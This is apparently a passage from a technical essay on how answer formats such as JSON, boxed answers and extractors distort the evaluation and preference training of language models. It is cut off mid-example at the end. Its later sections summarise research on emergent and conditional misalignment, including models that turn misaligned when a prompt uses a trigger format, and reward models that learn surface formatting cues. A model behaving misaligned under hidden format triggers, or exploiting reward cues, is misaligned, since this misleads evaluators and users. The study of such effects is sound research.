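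5. Ask a random subsample of the same questions in free form, convert the answers with an audited converter, and report both sets of results.

The subsample is especially important for fine-tuned models, since misalignment caused by fine-tuning can depend on the format.

Suppose a researcher asks a chat model 1,000 questions about candour under the four-value schema, then asks a random 200 of them again in free form. The results might be:

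| Answer | All 1,000, schema | The 200, schema | The 200, free form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 58% | 57% | 38% |
| No | 17% | 18% | 12% |
| Depends | 17% | 17% | 42% |
| Decline | 8% | 8% | 8% |

The first two columns are close, so the subsample represents the full set well. Among the 200 questions, "yes" makes up 76% of the definite answers in both formats. The schema captures which way the model leans but makes it look much more decided, because "depends" falls from 42% to 17%. With 200 answers, the margin of error on the 42% is about 7 points, far smaller than the 25-point drop.

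The researcher could report that, in free-form chat, the model gave a definite verdict on half the questions and recommended candour in about three-quarters of those. The 58% from the schema should appear beside that result, with a description of the schema.

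## Preference training on natural and on JSON answers

If a schema makes a model look more decided than it is, training the model on its schema-constrained answers could make it actually more decided. In 2024, Li and colleagues ran an early direct comparison of natural and JSON answers as training data. They gave logic problems to Llama 3 8B, an old and small model, collected both kinds of answer, and trained a separate copy of the model on each.

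### Building the logic problems

The method, MuseD (Multi-step Deduction), builds each problem backwards from its conclusion using syllogisms. A syllogism is an argument whose two premises share a term, called the middle term, that does not appear in the conclusion. For example, "All men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" share "man" and yield "Socrates is mortal". MuseD uses four types of statement (all S are P, no S are P, some S are P, some S are not P) and 15 valid patterns for combining them.

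Suppose the program starts with the conclusion "A is D". It picks a valid pattern and a new middle term, C, and replaces the conclusion with "A is C" and "C is D". Then it replaces "A is C" with "A is B" and "B is C". The problem now has three premises, and a solver needs two steps to derive "A is D". Each further replacement adds one premise and one step. The program can also add distracting premises that don't contradict the others.

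MuseD uses the names of Greek letters or invented words as terms, because real words would let a model answer from general knowledge, such as the fact that cats are animals. In some problems, the model must prove the conclusion. In others, it must judge whether a statement is correct, and the program negates the conclusion in half of these on average.

### Scoring a partial proof

To get JSON answers, Li and colleagues added their long format instruction and its worked examples to the problem. Asked whether "A is D" follows from "A is B", "B is C" and "C is D", the model might return this:

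```
{"steps": [
   {"condition": ["A is B", "B is C"],
    "conclusion": ["A is C"],
    "format_conclusion":
      {"Subject": "A", "Predicate": "C", "type": "A"}}],
 "result": "Correct"}
```

The value of "type" is a code for "all S are P" and is unrelated to the term A. The code and the two fields before it let a program check each step without interpreting a sentence.

The template printed in the paper isn't valid JSON, because it uses single quotation marks and has a comma instead of a colon after "type". About 95% of the untrained model's answers still counted as valid, so either the worked examples showed the correct form or the parser was lenient.

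Three scores reward good answers. The step score measures how much of the proof the model completed:

$$\text{step score} = \frac{\text{middle terms eliminated}}{\text{middle terms in the problem}}$$

The middle terms are B and C. The answer above eliminates only B, so it scores 1/2. A second step from "A is C" and "C is D" to "A is D" would eliminate C and raise the score to 1. The other route, which derives "B is D" first, would also score 1. Eliminating the same term twice does not raise the score further.

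The result score is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. In a proof problem, the answer counts as right if the target statement appears anywhere in the model's reasoning, so the incomplete proof above still scores 1. The third score, which the paper calls the intent score, is 1 for valid JSON and 0 for anything else.

Three more scores count faults: wrong steps, repeated steps, and "noise" steps that are irrelevant or that the program can't check.

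### From scores to preference pairs

Li and colleagues tried three rules for forming pairs. Rule P requires the chosen answer to have a higher step score than the rejected one and a result score at least as high. Rule PN uses all six scores, and the chosen answer must be at least as good on each and better on at least one. Rule R pairs a right final answer with a wrong one and ignores the steps.

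The rules can disagree about the same answers. Suppose a model gives three answers to one problem, all valid and without noise or repetition:

- Answer 1 completes the proof and gets the right result, but includes one wrong step.
- Answer 2 completes half the proof and gets the right result.
- Answer 3 completes half the proof and gets the wrong result.

| Possible pair | Rule P | Rule PN | Rule R |
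|---|---|---|---|
| 1 chosen over 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 1 chosen over 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 chosen over 3 | No | Yes | Yes |

With natural answers, the model trained on rule P's pairs reached the highest step score, 0.438, compared with 0.365 for PN and 0.347 for R. But PN reduced wrong steps from 0.85 to 0.67 per answer. The same stored answers produced 15,000 pairs under P, 11,000 under PN and 8,000 under R, so part of P's advantage may come from having more data.

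These results give researchers a reason to score steps as well as final answers. Steps are easier to score in JSON, but if JSON answers train a model poorly, researchers need a way to score the steps in natural answers, such as converting a copy of each answer to JSON.

### The training runs

Li and colleagues used rule P throughout the format comparison. They trained one reward model on about 15,000 natural pairs, one on 15,000 JSON pairs, and one on 16,000 pairs split evenly between the two formats. All three were also trained on about 270,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general collection of rated answers, so logic made up only about 5% of the training pairs.

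They followed the standard procedure for reward models, which usually treats the difference between two scores as the strength of a preference. If *r* is the reward model's score, the predicted probability that the chosen answer is better is

$$P(\text{chosen better}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training raises this probability for the pairs in the dataset. Any feature that separates chosen from rejected answers can help raise it, even if it has nothing to do with logic.

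Each reward model then supplied the rewards for one PPO run on Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already follows instructions. A fourth run used a reward model trained on UltraFeedback alone.

When Li and colleagues left out the general data and trained on only the natural logic pairs, the share of correct results fell to 49%, and the average score on outside logic tests fell to 0.199, no better than before training.

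### The three formats compared

The first four rows of the table come from the 2,000 MuseD test problems. The last row is the average accuracy on five public logic tests, where the models reasoned step by step in ordinary language.

| Measure | UltraFeedback only | Natural pairs added | JSON pairs added | Mixed pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step score | 0.314 | 0.438 | 0.374 | 0.446 |
| Result score | 0.573 | 0.698 | 0.621 | 0.693 |
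| Valid JSON | 99.1% | 99.3% | 97.3% | 99.3% |
| Wrong steps per answer | 1.25 | 0.85 | 1.09 | 1.14 |
| Outside logic tests | 0.411 | 0.491 | 0.457 | 0.460 |

Training on JSON pairs improved all the logic measures, but less than training on natural pairs did. The gain was about half as large in step score, 38% as large in result score and 57% as large on outside tests.

The paper reports a JSON validity rate for each model, so the models apparently took the MuseD test in JSON. If so, the model trained on natural pairs outscored the JSON-trained model even though the test used the format the JSON-trained model had been trained on. The model trained on natural pairs also produced valid JSON slightly more often.

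Li and colleagues conclude that natural answers are better than JSON answers or the mixture. Their evidence is clearer for the comparison with JSON. The mixed model had a slightly higher step score than the natural model, and its result score was lower by only 9 problems in 2,000. But it made a third more wrong steps and did worse on the outside tests.

The model trained on natural answers beat the one trained on JSON answers on all five outside tests, though two of the differences are negligible. On FOLIO, a set of about 200 expert-written problems, the difference is one question. On AR-LSAT, which has five options per question, every model trained with UltraFeedback scored close to the 20% expected from guessing. The model trained on natural answers sometimes rejected all five options and picked none, which counts as an error.

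### How the reward models judged the other format

Li and colleagues also tested each reward model on held-out pairs in both formats. The table shows how often each model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one.

| Logic pairs used in training | Accuracy on natural pairs | Accuracy on JSON pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 60.6% |
| Natural | 79.4% | 77.7% |
| JSON | 72.9% | 94.6% |
| Mixed | 79.7% | 91.3% |

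The reward model trained on natural answers was almost as accurate on JSON pairs as on natural ones. The model trained on JSON answers was highly accurate on JSON pairs but 22 points less accurate on natural pairs. Its high accuracy on JSON pairs did not lead to a better language model after PPO.

One hypothesis is that the JSON-trained reward model relied partly on surface cues, which are easily detected features that tend to accompany a high score but aren't what the score is supposed to measure. For example, an answer with two entries under "steps" will often have eliminated more middle terms than an answer with one. An answer that doesn't parse probably gets no credit for its steps, so a missing bracket could identify the rejected answer. A reward model could learn such cues from JSON pairs without learning much logic, and those cues would help little in scoring prose.

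Reward models do learn formatting cues of this kind. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance (2025)* describes a standard reward model trained on deliberately format-biased data. The model preferred the version of an answer with bold text 89.0% of the time and the version with a list 92.5% of the time. An unbiased model would be near 50% in both cases.

The bias also affects judgements of correctness. *SteerRM* (2026) suppresses the internal features that respond to formatting in six existing reward models. This raised their accuracy by 3.4 to 10.3 points on pairs containing a plain correct answer and a heavily formatted wrong one. Both studies concern the formatting of prose, so they make the hypothesis about JSON plausible but don't test it.

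Some of Li and colleagues' results count against the simplest version of the hypothesis. If the JSON-trained reward model had mainly learned to detect broken JSON, PPO should have made broken JSON rarer. Instead, 2.7% of answers were invalid, compared with 0.9% after training on UltraFeedback alone. The JSON-trained language model also wrote fewer noise steps than the UltraFeedback one, so it had not simply learned to pad its proofs with irrelevant statements.

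Errors in the labels could also explain why accuracy was lower on natural pairs. If a reward model is right about a share *a* of pairs, and a random share *e* of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is

$$a(1 - e) + (1 - a)e$$

If *a* is 94.6%, wrong labels on 17% of the natural pairs would reduce the measured accuracy to 79.4%. Natural answers are harder to score, so some labeling errors are likely.

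Most of those errors would have to be in the step scores, because a reward model trained on natural pairs under rule R, which uses only final results, reached 94.0% accuracy on held-out pairs of the same kind. That accuracy would have been very unlikely if more than about 6% of those labels had contained random errors. It may be easy for a program to read a final verdict in prose and much harder for it to identify which middle terms the argument has eliminated.

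A direct test would change the logic of a JSON answer but keep its shape, for instance by replacing C with another term in one correct conclusion. The score should fall if the reward model has learned logic, but not if it counts steps. Researchers could also check how well simple counts predict the labels. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures biases in prose by counting characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. For MuseD, researchers would count steps, missing fields and repeated conclusions.

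The reverse transfer, from prose to structured answers, also depends on the training data. *ToolRM* (2025) argues that reward models trained on natural language are poorly suited to tool calls, and reports that one trained on tool-call preferences outperformed much larger general ones. Li and colleagues' first row is consistent with this, as training on general data alone gave only 60.6% on JSON pairs. Adding natural pairs about the same kind of logic raised that to 77.7%, so much of what the reward model needed was knowledge of the subject rather than the format.

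### How firm the result is

The gap in result scores is 7.7 percentage points. With 2,000 test problems per model, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.698 \times 0.302}{2000} + \frac{0.621 \times 0.379}{2000}} \approx 0.015$$

The gap is therefore about five standard errors, so the choice of test problems is very unlikely to explain it. But this calculation does not account for variation between training runs. Li and colleagues trained one model per condition, and a second run with the same data could have given a different score.

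Other runs in the paper give some idea of how much scores can vary. One used the same reward model and prompts but ordered the logic prompts from easy to hard. Another drew the same number of logic prompts from a larger pool. The table shows how far each run fell below the original natural-trained model.

| Change from the natural-trained model | Result score | Outside logic tests |
|---|---|---|
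| Prompts sorted by difficulty | −0.012 | −0.031 |
| Different sample of prompts | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| JSON pairs instead of natural pairs | −0.077 | −0.034 |

Sorting the prompts hurt performance on outside tests almost as much as switching to JSON did, so those tests are weak evidence about the effect of format. The gap on MuseD's own problems is more convincing because it is three to six times as large as the effect of the other two changes, although comparing two runs is much less reliable than repeating each condition several times.

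A difference in the number of prompts could also explain part of the gap. The natural condition used 6,587 logic prompts during PPO, and the paper doesn't give a number for the JSON condition. When Li and colleagues increased the natural condition's prompts to 20,000, the result score rose from 0.698 to 0.759. If the 15,000 JSON pairs came from fewer problems, the JSON condition would have had fewer logic prompts for PPO.

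It is also unclear whether the JSON condition's model wrote JSON or prose during PPO. Li and colleagues say they reused the prompts from reward-model training. If those prompts included the JSON template, the model wrote JSON, and a reward model suited to JSON scored its answers. If they contained only the problem, the model wrote prose, on which the reward model was only 72.9% accurate. In that case, the experiment would mostly show the harm from a mismatch in format between the preference pairs and the PPO answers.

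The paper says only that scoring natural answers needs "additional operations", and it defines the scores mostly in terms that suit the JSON fields. The operations could have been search patterns, a judge model or conversion to JSON, each of which produces different errors. Errors in the natural labels would normally weaken the natural condition, so they can't easily explain why it did better. However, a lenient judge model that gave clear writing higher scores might have added a useful preference that the JSON labels lacked.

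The JSON answers may also have been lower in quality. The template asks for much more than a verdict, and Lee and colleagues found that format instructions lower the accuracy of many open-weight models. If Llama 3 8B reasoned worse under the template, the chosen JSON answers would have been weaker training examples than the chosen natural ones. The format would then have caused the loss when the model wrote the answers, before any training on them.

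The untrained model's reported step score of 0.00 could be a misprint or a scoring failure. About 95% of that model's answers were valid JSON, and 57% had the right result. A model that can fill in the template should eliminate at least one middle term somewhere in 2,000 problems, 194 of which need only one step. Also, according to the text, training on UltraFeedback barely raised the step score, but the table shows a rise from 0.00 to 0.31. Comparisons with the UltraFeedback model are therefore safer than comparisons with the untrained one.

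The JSON-trained model did slightly better on general ability, averaging 55.4 on nine standard tests against 54.8 for the natural-trained model. Almost 90% of the difference comes from grade-school mathematics, where the JSON-trained model scored 39.0% and the natural-trained model 34.6%. Both scores are suspiciously low, because Tam and colleagues measured 75% for Llama 3 8B answering the same kind of problem in prose. The test's answer extractor may have missed many correct answers, in which case the gap could reflect how easily it read each model's answers. Lyu found that reinforcement learning can produce this kind of format gain, which the next section examines.

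### A cleaner comparison

Most of these problems would disappear if both formats contained the same answers. A researcher could collect pairs of natural answers, convert a copy of each pair to JSON without changing the reasoning, and use the same labels for both versions. The researcher could then train models on each version several times with different random seeds and test every model in both formats.

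This works for logic because the JSON template can hold the whole proof. Converting advice about the friend's business plan to JSON would lose more, because a tactful answer and a blunt one can both become "yes", which leaves no preference to learn. Training on schemas could therefore do more harm to advice than it did to logic, although MuseD provides no evidence on this.

DPO would also need its own test, because in MuseD the pairs influenced the language model only through the reward model's scores. With DPO, a pair that differs by one missing brace would also affect the probabilities of the reasoning around it.

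*Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes a training stage, meant to repair a model's formatting, that applied DPO only to the format-specific text so that it didn't penalize sound reasoning in the rejected answers. For alignment training on JSON pairs, a researcher could try the opposite and exclude the braces and field names. The model would then learn only from the values, though it would still read the JSON around them.

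### Later comparisons of training formats

The closest later comparison uses logical symbols instead of JSON. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on proofs in four styles. The first was ordinary language. The second defined variables and predicates, then reasoned in symbols. The third did the same but kept only the facts the proof needed, and the fourth used symbols without defining them first.

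The training used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good answers, with no rejected answers and no reward model. The answers in all four styles came from problems with known correct proofs. This avoids a weakness of MuseD, where the structured answers could be worse simply because the model reasoned poorly while writing them.

The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B in per cent. The training problems were mostly easier ones from the sources of the first two tests, and none came from the last two.

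| Training proofs | FLD | ProntoQA | FOLIO | Multi-LogiEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 64.6 | 54.7 | 40.5 |
| Ordinary language | 67.5 | 99.6 | 57.1 | 71.3 |
| Symbols with definitions | 63.2 | 99.8 | 56.2 | 59.7 |
| Symbols, needed facts only | 66.7 | 91.0 | 54.7 | 50.8 |
| Symbols without definitions | 52.8 | 98.8 | 48.3 | 53.9 |

Training on natural language gave the best or nearly the best score on every test, and its lead was largest on Multi-LogiEval, which was new to the model. Qwen also scored highest on Multi-LogiEval after training on natural language, with 64.3% against 61.0% for the best symbolic style. Zhou and colleagues suggest that natural-language proofs are easier to learn from because models see mostly natural language in their original training.

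Zhou and colleagues found that training on symbols produced more answers in which every step applied a single rule, an advantage that accuracy doesn't measure. For Llama, 24.7% of answers did so after training on symbols with definitions, compared with 13.0% after training on ordinary language. Qwen showed a similar difference. Training on ordinary language gave Llama more answers in which every step was valid (40.9%, against 35.0% with symbols), but for Qwen, training on symbols gave more (35.3% against 27.6%). A developer who wants proofs that a program can check one step at a time might accept somewhat lower accuracy to get them.

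This result agrees with MuseD on accuracy, with newer models and a different training method. But a model that learns symbolic proofs must also learn to translate sentences into logic, which JSON fields containing ordinary sentences don't require. The accuracy loss from symbols could therefore be larger than the loss from JSON.

Training on structured reasoning can also improve unstructured answers. *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models on three-stage reasoning, then tested them with prompts that didn't mention the stages. Accuracy rose by 2.3 to 7.6 points. The stages were written in ordinary sentences, so the result suggests that organizing the reasoning is not harmful in itself.

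One comparison includes both DPO and real JSON. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) compares free reasoning followed by a JSON action with putting both the reasoning and the action inside the JSON object. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO did best in both formats, and the stricter format changed absolute scores only slightly. It may have done little harm because it left room for reasoning.

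Reinforcement learning often uses that first arrangement now. In *Trace* (2026), which trains models on visual problems, the model reasons freely and must end with a JSON object containing only the answer. The reward is

$$R = 0.95\,R_{\text{answer}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{format}}$$

where each term is 1 or 0. A correct answer in the right form earns 1, and a wrong one in the right form earns 0.05. The format term is just large enough to keep the object readable, and no part of the reward depends on how the model writes its reasoning.

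*MulFeRL* (2026) illustrates why a developer might want to leave a model's reasoning free-form. For a fair comparison, it required two competing reinforcement-learning methods to use its structured output format. The paper suggests that this format used up tokens, restricted how the models organized their reasoning on harder problems, and increased the risk of invalid or cut-off answers.

In MuseD, the reward model trained on a mix of natural and JSON pairs matched the natural-trained model on natural pairs, though it had trained on only about half as many of them. On JSON pairs, it came within about 3 points of the JSON-trained model. A developer who needs one reward model for both chat and software could reasonably prefer the mixed model.

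Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, give stronger evidence for mixing formats, though they varied the form of the question and did not use JSON. They rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, fine-tuned GLM4-9B on different mixtures, and measured how often it could answer the same question in all four forms.

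| Training data | Multiple choice | Open questions | Correct in all four forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| 30% of questions in all four forms | 51.6% | 30.7% | 17.0% |
| Every question in all four forms | 52.7% | 34.2% | 19.6% |

The models in the second and third rows were trained on the same number of examples. Training on multiple choice alone improved multiple-choice accuracy by 5.5 points but did not improve open answers. Replacing some of those examples with other forms of the same questions improved open answers by 4 points, though multiple-choice accuracy rose less. A researcher who scored only multiple choice would therefore have picked the model that did not improve on open answers.

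Liu and colleagues showed the model the same question in several forms, with the same correct answer each time. Li and colleagues mixed samples from two separate sets of pairs, so many problems may have appeared in only one format. Including a JSON version of each natural answer would make the two designs more similar, and might make a mixture more useful than it was in MuseD.

Training on one structured format doesn't always interfere with another. *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (2026) trained copies of OLMo 2 with rewards for either JSON or XML answers, using three random seeds, and then tested each copy on both formats. The training format changed how often the copies answered in the requested format by only 0.45 percentage points on average, and copies trained on one format didn't get worse at the other. Before training, the model followed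 both kinds of request about 98% of the time, so it had little left to learn about either. Llama 3 8B started from a similar level on MuseD, with 95% valid JSON, so its JSON training is less likely to have mainly taught it syntax.

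## Checking whether training taught the behaviour or the format

A model can score higher after training because its answers are better or because it now puts them where the extractor can find them. Re-scoring stored outputs can reveal whether the placement caused the gain. Training can also teach a behaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data, and detecting this requires testing the trained model in more than one format.

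### Splitting a measured gain

The running-speed question that Lyu used to compare two models comes from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. The base model was Qwen2.5-7B, and the trained model came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public set of models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. A gain on ARC-Challenge would therefore suggest that the training improved more than the model's mathematical ability.

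Lyu scored the same stored outputs with two kinds of extractor. One kind came from public code, and its result is the reported gain. The other was a single fixed extractor, which accepts a stated answer in several forms from either model. If *A<sub>h</sub>* is accuracy according to the public extractor and *A<sub>f</sub>* is accuracy according to the fixed one, then

$$g_{\text{reported}} = A_h(\text{trained}) - A_h(\text{base}), \qquad g_{\text{fixed}} = A_f(\text{trained}) - A_f(\text{base})$$

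$$\text{format gain} = g_{\text{reported}} - g_{\text{fixed}}$$

On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the format gain was 30.6 − 9.8 = 20.8 percentage points, or 68% of the reported gain.

The fixed extractor looks for a letter in a box, then for one after a phrase such as "the answer is", and then in a few other places. If it finds nothing, the answer counts as wrong, whichever model gave it. The extractor never drops a question, because skipping hard ones might raise its accuracy.

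The next table shows how much the gain on these 500 questions depends on the extractor.

| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain from training, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Two box-only extractors | The last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | A box, then a stated answer in the text | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math's extractor | A box, then stated answers and letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals' extractor | A line such as "Answer: B" | −1.8 |

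Even 9.8 points is probably too high an estimate of the gain in accuracy. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's outputs and 7 of the trained model's. Qwen2.5-Math's extractor found the correct answer in 43 of those 56, mostly where the model had written out a whole option on its own line. Language models that read both models' answers to 80 of the questions judged the two equally accurate, at 90% each. Eighty questions are too few to rule out a small gain in accuracy, but the format gain on this test may be closer to 30 points than to 21.

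Lyu repeated the comparison over 112 combinations of model pair, test and prompt. The median gap between the largest and smallest gains measured with different public extractors on the same outputs was 15 points. Part of this gap comes from using extractors with prompts they weren't designed for. The simple-evals extractor needs an "Answer:" line, which Lyu's prompts didn't request. Excluding that package's two extractors lowers the median to about 10 points.

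### How common the format gain is

Four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters showed a clear gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. The average gain on these tests was 22.5 points when measured with public extractors and 4.0 points with the fixed extractor. Over all 46 comparisons, 82% of the reported gain was format gain. The figure was 77% when language models read a sample of the answers in place of the fixed extractor.

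The cause was a change in where the models put their answers. Across a slightly larger group of pairs, the base models boxed 27% of their readable answers to these tests, and the trained models boxed 58%. Asking for a box in the prompt lowered the format share only from 86% to 79%. On free-form mathematics, both base and trained models boxed at least 96% of their readable answers, and box-only extractors showed almost no format gain.

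The 82% depends on Lyu's prompts and on which extractors Lyu applied to which tests, so it doesn't estimate how much published results exaggerate. Nearly all of the reported gain came from extractors that look for a box first. For Qwen2.5-Math's extractor alone, which also searches the text, the format share was 56%. Published results can still have the same weakness, since 13 of 17 comparable results in recent releases came from extracting answers from text.

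A 2025 essay by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, had already raised the problem that baseline scores can be measured too low. According to Lyu's summary, they examined seven reinforcement-learning papers and found that most reported lower accuracy for the base model than the official figures. They named answer format and parsing among the causes.

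A baseline that is too low inflates the gain even if the trained model's score is right. If a base model's true accuracy is 60%, a paper that reports 45% for it and 65% for the trained model shows a gain of 20 points instead of 5. Comparing the reported baseline with official figures can't show how much of the 15-point error comes from the extractor, because the prompts and sampling settings may also differ. Lyu's method isolates the extractor's effect by keeping the outputs fixed.

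### A larger model and a third kind of gain

Lyu found almost no format gain in one larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with DAPO, another reinforcement-learning method. The format share was 2.1% across nine comparisons. The base model already boxed its answer in 99.2% of outputs when the prompt asked for a box, so training could hardly make its answers easier to find.

The result is less reassuring when the prompt didn't ask for a box. One box-only extractor could read at most 3% of the base model's outputs and 12–19% of the trained model's. It showed gains of about 10 to 12 points, all from the few answers that the trained model had boxed. The fixed extractor read most outputs from both models and showed gains of about 10 to 13 points. The gains were similar even though the two extractors read largely different answers.

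In this pair, 86% of the reported gain came from prompts without the request, so the 2.1% doesn't show that box-only extractors are safe for large models. A single pair also can't show whether the difference comes from the model's size, the training method or the base model.

Some gains come from something other than better answers or where the answers are placed. In a pilot on MMLU, a general knowledge test, the measured gain for one pair of 7-billion-parameter models was 18.0 points with a box-only extractor and 12.4 with the fixed extractor. The table breaks down the 12.4 points by source.

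| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with an answer the fixed extractor could read | 54.8% | 75.8% |
| Share of those answers that were correct | 55.8% | 56.7% |
| Accuracy over all questions | 30.6% | 43.0% |

The last row is the product of the other two. If only the share of readable answers had changed, accuracy would have risen by (0.758 − 0.548) × 0.558, or 11.7 points. The reported gain of 18.0 points therefore consists of 5.6 points from where the model put its answers, 11.7 from stating an answer more often, and 0.7 from more accurate answers. This split is approximate because the two models gave readable answers to different sets of questions.

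Lyu doesn't count those 11.7 points as format gain, because a model that states an answer more often is more useful. But they are not evidence that the model knows more. Similarly, in a study of the business-plan question, a model that learned to give a verdict where it used to ramble could recommend candour more often without favouring it any more than before.

These checks need only the stored outputs of both models. They could show, for example, whether the JSON-trained model in MuseD really was better at grade-school mathematics than the natural-trained one.

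### Harmful training data in two formats

An extractor cannot detect a behaviour that the test prompts do not trigger. Research on emergent misalignment provides the best evidence that the format of training data affects when a learned behaviour appears.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* rewrote training examples in another format, changing both the prompts and the answers. In one original example, the user asks what kind of music the assistant likes, and the assistant answers that it has "a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos". In the rewritten version, the user asks for a Python function that returns the assistant's favourite kind of music, and the function returns the same sentence.

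Changing the format reduced the rate of misaligned but coherent answers to ordinary questions for every model and dataset tested, by an average of 52.5%.

The paper's explanation is that misalignment spreads most to prompts that resemble the training data. To measure resemblance, it compares activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. The closer a test prompt's activations were to the average for the training prompts, the more harmful the trained model's answers tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Requests for advice resemble the ordinary test questions more than coding tasks do, so training on harmful advice should affect answers to those questions more.

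The results for insecure code don't clearly confirm this. The paper rewrote that dataset in the opposite direction, from code to advice. Its introduction says that the advice format produces more misalignment, but a figure caption says that misalignment fell when the format changed from advice to code "and vice versa". If both changes reduced misalignment, the rewriting itself may have weakened the data's effect.

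The scores also come from a judge model, GPT-5.4. On 200 answers from another part of the study, its harmfulness scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human scores. That is probably good enough to detect a large difference between averages, since random errors partly cancel out. But the judge could still be biased by format, for example by scoring answers that look like code more leniently. Reporting agreement separately for models trained on advice and on code would have made the human check more informative.

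The paper also reports that format had an effect inside the models. A "misalignment direction", a pattern in the activations associated with misaligned answers, was extracted from each trained model. Cosine similarity measures how alike two directions are, from 1 for the same direction through 0 for unrelated ones to −1 for opposites. The table gives average similarities for Qwen2.5-32B.

| Training sets compared | Content | Format | Similarity |
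|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice and unusual tastes | Different | Both conversational | 0.80 |
| Medical advice and the same advice as code | Same | Different | 0.46 |
| Medical advice and unusual tastes as code | Different | Different | −0.12 |

In one comparison, two training sets with the same format produced more similar directions than two with the same content. A repair based on one format can therefore fail in another. When the researchers took the direction found in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the medical model's own direction instead lowered them to 1.3%.

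Code contains instructions for a computer, while JSON only stores data, so asking for a function changes the task more than asking for an object with a "reason" field. JSON also appears in many harmless settings, so a model may associate it less strongly with insecure code. These experiments make it plausible that training on JSON answers has effects limited to JSON, but they don't measure such effects.

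### Models that misbehave only in some formats

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models that seem aligned in standard tests but misbehave when a prompt contains cues from harmful training data. Betley and colleagues, who discovered emergent misalignment, had already noticed that models trained on insecure code were more misaligned in a coding context.

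In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and harmless chat data. They asked each trained model eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, and collected 100 answers to each. They then repeated the questions with an instruction to put the answer in a Python string. The string could hold any text, so the instruction changed the format without asking for a program.

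The table shows the share of misaligned answers in this and two related experiments.

| Model and training | Cue in the prompt | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% chat | Answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code and 80% chat | Answer as a Python string | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | Answer as a Python string | Near zero | 0.41% |
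| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | A note that the request is for a class | Near zero | 7.1% |

The cues alone don't explain these results. GPT-4o without the extra training gave no misaligned answers under the Python instruction, and GPT-4.1 trained on secure code gave almost none with the classroom note. The effect also depends on the model, since GPT-4o trained on the teaching data gave only 0.3% misaligned answers with that note.

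The result for 10,000 chat examples is weaker than the first two. The rate with the cue, 0.41%, is about ten times the rate without it, but at that rate three trained models with 800 answers each would produce only about ten misaligned answers. The chat training had removed most of the conditional misalignment, but in the mixtures, chat data almost eliminated misalignment on the standard test and left a great deal of it under the Python instruction.

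The topic of a question can also act as a cue. After training on a mixture with 20% poisonous fish recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned replies to "I feel bored on a fishing trip" 8.7% of the time, but never when the question was about a road trip. A test in several formats would miss this problem if it asked only about road trips.

Another dataset in the study uses a format closer to an arbitrary one such as JSON. It contains 90 answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Each of the 90 questions tells the model to put its answer in quotation marks between a start marker and an end marker. The other 3,000 examples are ordinary and don't use this format. After training on this dataset, GPT-4.1 behaved normally without the markers. When a prompt asked for them, it gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the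 open questions.

These markers have nothing to do with code, so a format can become a trigger without an obvious link to harm. JSON could plausibly work the same way. If a training set rewards flattery only in JSON examples and candour only in prose examples, the trained model might tell a user in chat that her friend's plan has a serious flaw, but return "no" when an application requests a JSON answer on whether to tell the friend. An evaluation run only in chat would not detect this difference.

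### Training the format on purpose

Sometimes a developer wants to teach a model a format and nothing else. For example, *Every FLOP Counts* used a DPO stage to repair the formatting of its Ling models. The chosen and rejected answers in each pair contained the same reasoning and differed only in formatting.

A mask limited the training to the formatting. With a mask value *m<sub>t</sub>* for each token, the DPO loss for one pair, which training tries to reduce, is

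$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_{\text{chosen}}) - s(y_{\text{rejected}})\,]\big), \qquad s(y) = \sum_t m_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here π is the model in training, π<sub>ref</sub> is the frozen copy, *x* is the prompt, β is a constant that sets the strength of the preference, and σ turns the difference into a probability. Ordinary DPO sets every *m<sub>t</sub>* to 1, while format-only training sets it to 1 for formatting tokens and 0 for the rest.

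The mask may seem unnecessary if the reasoning is identical, because identical text should cancel out. But it cancels only up to the first difference in formatting. Suppose the prompt asks for JSON and the pair is:

```
Chosen:   {"reason": "She is about to sign a lease", "answer": "yes"}
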